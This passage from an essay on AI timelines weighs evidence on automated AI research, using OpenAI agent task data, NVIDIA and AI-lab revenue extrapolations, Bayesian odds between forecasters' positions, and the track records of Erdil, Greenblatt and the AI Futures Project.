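| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we extend these scores with the logistic curve used earlier for the Remote Labor Index, both reach 95% in mid-2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. However, OpenAI estimates success on tasks its employees gave to agents, and employees may have delegated different tasks as agents improved. Success rates also varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

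A successful result may not show how much help the AI needed from people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before OpenAI's September update, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

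OpenAI is using agents much more than it did. In September it ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. A Russian account of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, gives the latest figure as 5.7 eight-hour agent days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. However, by OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's models also score higher on its own version of the index than on Epoch's. Researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

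So agent time has increased more than tenfold, while the pace of progress has changed much less. Some benefits may not have reached finished models yet. But the pattern fits OpenAI's (2026) warning in September that as agents take over the easier tasks, the ones they can't do take up more of researchers' time and limit further progress. OpenAI added that computing power might become a tighter limit later.

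OpenAI's researchers also said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If a team's output fell in proportion to its computing power, agents that made up for losing 30% of it would make the team about 1.4 times as productive. Losing 30% of computing power would probably reduce output by less than 30%, so the implied speed-up is smaller. This is a rough calculation from a survey of about 100 people, who may have assumed that they could keep using older agents. It is still a useful contrast to the 12-fold gain reported at Anthropic, because respondents had to weigh agents against something they would miss.

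Differences in method probably explain some of the gap between the two companies, and Anthropic may also be ahead. Naam bases his case against benchmark trends on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. The strongest evidence of acceleration and the strongest evidence of messy, limited automation therefore come from different companies.

### From automated research to all remote work

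Even if AI took over all AI research, other work would remain to be automated. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own because software can often check the results. An AI might keep finding faster training methods and still be poor at negotiating a contract or working out what a confused manager wants. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, but that a narrow system could make a discovery that quickly improved AI at everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

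To fully automate remote work, the accelerated research would have to produce models that can learn these less tidy jobs. The companies would need either examples of the work or a way for models to learn on the job, as well as time to train the models and enough chips to run them at a reasonable cost.

How long AI takes to learn the rest of remote work depends on which steps can go faster. Suppose it would need 15 more years at today's pace, and that automated researchers make software progress five times as fast. If all the remaining work is software research, the wait shrinks to three years. If five of the 15 years are spent collecting data and building chips, and those steps don't speed up, the wait shrinks to seven. Making software research ten times as fast, instead of five, would then save only one more year.

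Greenblatt expects the wider milestone to follow within about a year, which assumes that little of the remaining work is of this slow kind. Halstead allows for delays that the AI Futures Project's model might miss, but thinks a gap of five years or more between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task becomes quite unlikely once AI also speeds up chip design and production. Erdil could accept a short gap too, because if AI research is about as hard to automate as everything else, little will be left to automate once AI can do it. In that case, though, automating the research itself will take much longer than Greenblatt expects.

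## How far the evidence favours either position

Erdil and Greenblatt both published their extrapolations in spring 2025, so we can check them against more than a year of later data. But a good fit isn't enough to favour a position, because its rival may fit equally well. A forecaster should ask how much more probable the data were under one position than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the data if A is right ÷ probability of the data if B is right)

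Suppose someone thinks two positions are equally likely, and the data are three times as probable under one of them. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of that position, which is a probability of 75%. If the data are equally probable under both, the odds should not change.

### Three curves for NVIDIA's revenue

Erdil's essay compares three curves for NVIDIA's revenue, all starting from $157 billion in January 2025. One is a straight line that adds $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter. The other two start by doubling yearly, one with a 30% slowdown per doubling and the other with no slowdown.

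| Quarter ending | Straight line | 30% slowdown | No slowdown | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $217 billion | $249 billion | $264 billion | $228 billion |
| January 2026 | $237 billion | $284 billion | $314 billion | $272 billion |
| April 2026 | $257 billion | $321 billion | $373 billion | $326 billion |
| July 2026 | $277 billion | $361 billion | $444 billion | $385 billion |
| October 2026 | $297 billion | $403 billion | $528 billion | $463 billion |

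When NVIDIA (2025) announced its October 2025 results, its revenue was closest to the straight line. Six months later it was almost exactly on the 30% curve. By October 2026 it was about halfway between the 30% curve and the no-slowdown curve.

To turn these gaps into odds, we have to assume how much revenue usually differs from a correct forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms, revenue would land between 18% below and 22% above the correct forecast about two-thirds of the time. The relative probability of the data under each forecast is then exp(−½ × (gap ÷ 0.2)²), where the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast revenue.

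| Curve | Gap in October 2026 | Relative probability | Reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.44 | 0.08 | After 2270 |
| 30% slowdown | 0.14 | 0.78 | 2056 |
| No slowdown | −0.13 | 0.81 | Early 2032 |

The data favour either curved forecast over the straight line by a little more than nine to one. That does little to settle the dispute, because Erdil had already called the straight line too pessimistic. The odds between the two curved forecasts are almost exactly even, although their predicted dates are 24 years apart.

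If one forecaster began with 60% on the 30% slowdown and 20% on each of the others, and another began with 60% on no slowdown and 20% on each of the others, both should lower their probability for the straight line to about 3% after seeing the October figure. The first should then give the 30% slowdown 72%, and the second should give no slowdown 74%, so they would still disagree about as much as before.

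If the assumed error is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the odds against the straight line fall to less than three to one. The comparison between the two curves also depends on their initial growth rate, and a forecaster could get either result by choosing between two rates from the same NVIDIA accounts. If both curves start at 78% a year, NVIDIA's growth in the quarter to January 2025, the data favour no slowdown by 2.3 to one. If they start at 114%, its growth for that whole fiscal year, the data favour the 30% slowdown by two to one.

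If doubling starts out yearly, a slowdown of about 13% per doubling best fits the October figure, and the trend would reach $20 trillion in early 2037. But with an error of 0.2 either way, the data are consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to a slowdown of 38%, so the date could fall anywhere from before 2032 to after 2080.

More data will help, but slowly. By January 2028, three years from the start, revenue would be $1.26 trillion with no slowdown and $650 billion with a 30% slowdown, a ratio of about two. After four years the ratio would be nearly three. If revenue landed exactly on one of the curves in January 2028 and the usual error were still 0.2, the odds would be about 250 to one in favour of that curve. But forecast errors usually grow with time, and if they grew with the square root of time, the odds would be about 25 to one.

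NVIDIA's revenue may fall between the two curves. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expects revenue to grow by 75% in the fiscal year to January 2028. Applied to its results and guidance for the current year, that implies about $740 billion. For the same year, the 30% curve gives about $570 billion and the curve with no slowdown gives about $990 billion, so the forecast is again almost exactly halfway between them. If it is right, another year of accounts will do little to settle which position is correct.

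### How wrong revenue forecasts usually are

An error of 0.2 understates how far forecasts of AI companies' revenue can miss. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed with the groups that ran it, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, a miss of 0.64 in log terms after one year.

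Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the starting figure doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold. They underestimated this growth even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

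We can apply the same test to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their combined run rate was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, having roughly tripled in the year before. By August 2026 it would have reached about $38 billion if it had kept tripling each year, or $23 billion with a 30% slowdown per doubling. It actually reached $105 billion. If the usual error is 0.64, the data favour no slowdown by about five to one, or about three to one if errors grow with the square root of time.

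This is better evidence for Greenblatt than anything in NVIDIA's accounts, but both curves were badly wrong because neither allowed for growth speeding up. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that slowdowns don't come when predicted, but still expect one.

### Restarting the slowdown from today

Even a forecaster who still expects a 30% slowdown should expect an earlier date. On the original curve, NVIDIA's growth would have fallen from 100% a year to about 53% by October 2026, but it was 103%. If the slowdown starts only now, from that rate and revenue of $463 billion, revenue reaches $20 trillion in early 2043 instead of 2056.

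The recent faster growth might be temporary. If the growth rate soon drops back to 53% and then falls by 30% per doubling, the date is late 2053. So someone with Erdil's view of slowdowns should move their date earlier by about two to thirteen years, depending on whether they think the slowdown will start from 53% or from the current rate. The naive extrapolation still gives early 2032.

One of Erdil's reasons for expecting a slowdown has also weakened. He pointed to falling growth rates in NVIDIA's quarterly reports. They kept falling after he wrote, to 56% in the quarter ending July 2025, but then rose above 100%. His other reason, the record of earlier industries that grew fast and then slowed, is unaffected. He also wrote that he would be surprised if AI revenue at least doubled every year for eight years, and less than two of those years have passed.

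### Adding a chance of software-only acceleration

None of these curves includes the possibility that AI research speeds itself up. A forecaster who takes that seriously can treat it as a separate path and weight the two:

chance of arrival by year t = w × (chance by t on the software path) + (1 − w) × (chance by t on the trend path)

Here w is the probability that the world is on the software path. This example assumes that the median time from now to full automation is 5 years on that path and 25 years on the path where the trend gradually slows. It also assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed on each path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the software path and 0.6 on the trend path. About two-thirds of the probability falls between 3 and 8 years on the software path, and between 14 and 46 years on the trend path. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody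 has estimated them from data.

| Weight on software path | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 23 years |
| 30% | 15% | 32% | 18 years |
| 50% | 25% | 49% | 10 years |

The median is a poor measure of the software path's effect. At a weight of 10%, the path moves the median by only two years, from 25 to 23, but supplies 94% of the chance of arrival within five years. For planning over the next five years, the weight w therefore matters far more than whether the slowdown per doubling is 20% or 30%. Raising the weight from 10% to 30% brings the median forward by five years, while raising it from 30% to 50% brings it forward by nearly eight, because the median is then crossing the range between the two paths' likely arrival times, where there is little probability.

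The 94% depends heavily on the probability the trend path assigns to unusually fast growth. With a spread of 0.6, that path has less than a 0.4% chance of arrival within five years. This looks too low, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic could reach Greenblatt's $2 trillion in under three years if it tripled every year. Widening the spread to 0.9 raises the chance to nearly 4%. At a weight of 10%, this cuts the software path's share of the five-year total from 94% to about 60%, but moves the median by only one year.

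Erdil's median of about 20 years and his 30% chance within ten are close to the mixture's row with a 30% weight on the fast path. But he gave only a 10% chance to a narrowly defined version of software-only acceleration, so most of his probability on the next ten years must come from other futures, such as revenue continuing to grow at its current rate.

The weight on the software path, w, should change only in response to evidence that is more likely on one path than the other. NVIDIA's revenue to date shouldn't change it, because revenue would be much the same on either path. METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic might change it. If a forecaster thought that result three times as likely on the software path as on the trend path, a weight of 10% would become 25%. The median would fall from 23 years to 19, and the chance within five years would rise from 5% to 13%. The factor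 of three is a guess, and someone who attributed the result to a single unusually good model would use a smaller one.

### Are revenue trends evidence at all?

The calculations so far assume that revenue helps predict when AI will be able to do all remote work, but forecasters disagree about how much it helps.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader asked why the project trusted revenue less than its own model. The reader thought revenue was harder to game than benchmarks and had a clearer endpoint, since a company earning as much as the whole economy must have very powerful AI. Lifland replied that extrapolating revenue was useful but provided much less evidence than the model. A forecaster has to choose whose revenue to extrapolate and then predict how growth will change, and Lifland didn't see how anyone could make that prediction without thinking about what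 AI would be capable of.

Kokotajlo agreed with him but thought the gap was small, at least compared with extending the time horizon of coding tasks, and said a mix of methods would be ideal. The project has since moved partway towards the reader's position. Its August forecast uses revenue in one of three methods, and assumes that revenue rises with capability. This answers Lifland's objection about predicting growth, but the forecaster still has to guess what revenue would signal the milestone. A capability model has a similar weakness, because someone has to guess what level of capability would be enough.

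Another participant in that discussion proposed a more concrete indicator, revenue growth. Most successful startups slow down soon after a burst of very fast growth because they don't keep replacing their product with a much better one. If AI companies were still more than doubling their revenue each year once it had reached around $100 billion, that would suggest that AI's potential economic value was higher than people realise, or that the companies were making real progress towards AI that could transform the economy.

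OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has now passed $100 billion, and it was growing much faster than the test requires when it did. But the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If revenue starts at $105 billion in August 2026, growing threefold a year, and its growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, it would still multiply by 2.4 in the following year. It would fail the test only in the second year, when it would multiply by 1.8. Someone who shares Erdil's view should therefore expect the companies to pass in 2027, so we would learn little from a pass that year and much more from the result in August 2028.

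A sceptic in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion in May 2026 rejected the whole approach, arguing that extending a trend without explaining its cause provides no evidence at all. If Anthropic's growth continued for a few years, its revenue would exceed world economic output. But a sandwich chain growing at 15% a year would also eventually outgrow the US economy, and nobody takes that as evidence that the chain will invent superhuman AI.

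The sceptic calculated that the sandwich chain would need 30 years, but at 15% a year, starting from $4.2 billion, it would need more than 60. The comparison is loose, though this doesn't justify the extrapolation. The chain would have to keep its growth rate through about 13 doublings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need a little over four to reach $2 trillion and have recently been doubling in months.

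The person defending revenue as evidence replied similarly that growth only has to continue until revenue reaches a level that would be hard to explain without very capable AI, and that revenue is getting closer to that level. They also argued that the growth has a cause, since customers pay more as the models become more capable. Another participant put the level at about $6 trillion, by valuing the world's knowledge work at $35 trillion and assuming that AI creates six times as much value as it earns. Both versions still assume that revenue and capability rise together all the way to that level, but AI that could never do some remote jobs might earn trillions from the others.

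Someone else suggested expecting a trend that nobody can explain to last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, this rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting t more. By August 2026, AI companies' revenue had been growing rapidly for about three and a half years. Tripling annually, it would take another 2.7 years to reach $2 trillion, and the rule gives the trend a 56% chance of lasting that long. In 2025, when revenue had much further to go, Greenblatt gave about a 30% chance that growth would hold steady or speed up all the way to $2 trillion. The sceptic objected that the rule has no scientific basis and treats every moment as the halfway point, even a show's closing night. The rule is a starting point for someone who has no other information about a trend, but AI forecasters have a good deal.

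The sceptic also offered a bet that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The outcome looks close. If annualised revenue was about $82 billion at the end of September 2026 and keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach about $230 billion by then. With a 30% slowdown per doubling, it would reach about $190 billion, and if it only triples annually, about $170 billion. The sceptic cited a leaked projection in which Anthropic expected revenue of $150 billion for 2029. If annualised revenue triples each year, it would pass that figure in mid-2027.

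### Track records and changes of mind

If short timelines came from a better understanding of AI, people who hold them should have made better predictions so far. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey found no clear sign of this. People who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 scored very slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

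The respondents did much better on benchmarks than on revenue:

| Measure | Before | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

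Equal scores make sense if timelines depend mostly on what people think benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil can expect test scores to rise as quickly as Lifland expects and still put full automation much later, because he doesn't think high scores bring AI close to doing whole jobs. In that case, correct predictions of next year's test scores are little evidence of which of them is right.

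Revenue is more awkward for Erdil because he chose it as his measure. In early 2025 he expected the leading AI companies to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year in 2028 or 2029. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in August 2026. A run rate reaches a given level some months before annual revenue does, but his forecast was still more than a year too late. Greenblatt's extrapolation was also too low, though by less.

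Forecasters at the other extreme have overestimated the speed of progress. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario AI 2027 with events and judged that progress was at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much AI would matter to the public. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI companies by mid-2026, which the project thinks it would have heard about by now if it had happened. The project graded its own work and chose which measures to include, so an outside judge might give a different range. Still, progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed would be a much smaller error than being off by half on revenue within a year.

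Greenblatt has both lowered and raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the start of 2029. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered it from 25% to 15%. He had thought that much larger training runs might cause a sudden jump in 2025, but they didn't. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 less, from 50% to 45%. By April 2026, according to Redwood Research, he had raised the 2029 figure to about 26%, after several models in a row beat his expectations.

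Both of Greenblatt's updates changed the odds by about a factor of two, toward later automation after a disappointing year and toward earlier automation after a few impressive months. Between the two updates, he had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests when the work was easy to check and needed no new ideas, but the actual ratio seemed to be about 20. He also says that his numbers aren't very stable and that he changed them noticeably within a single week just by thinking more.

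The same models surprised other forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises a forecast made about a month earlier, in early 2026, that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Agents already seemed to have time horizons of more than a hundred hours on some software tasks. The paper also questions whether the measure still means much at that length, since several people can divide up weeks of work but not an hour spent fixing one bug.

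FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Someone who expects to move their date earlier after the next model comes out already has a reason to move it now. Likewise, someone who expects revenue growth to slow next year should already include that in their forecast, and should push the date back only if growth slows more sharply than expected.
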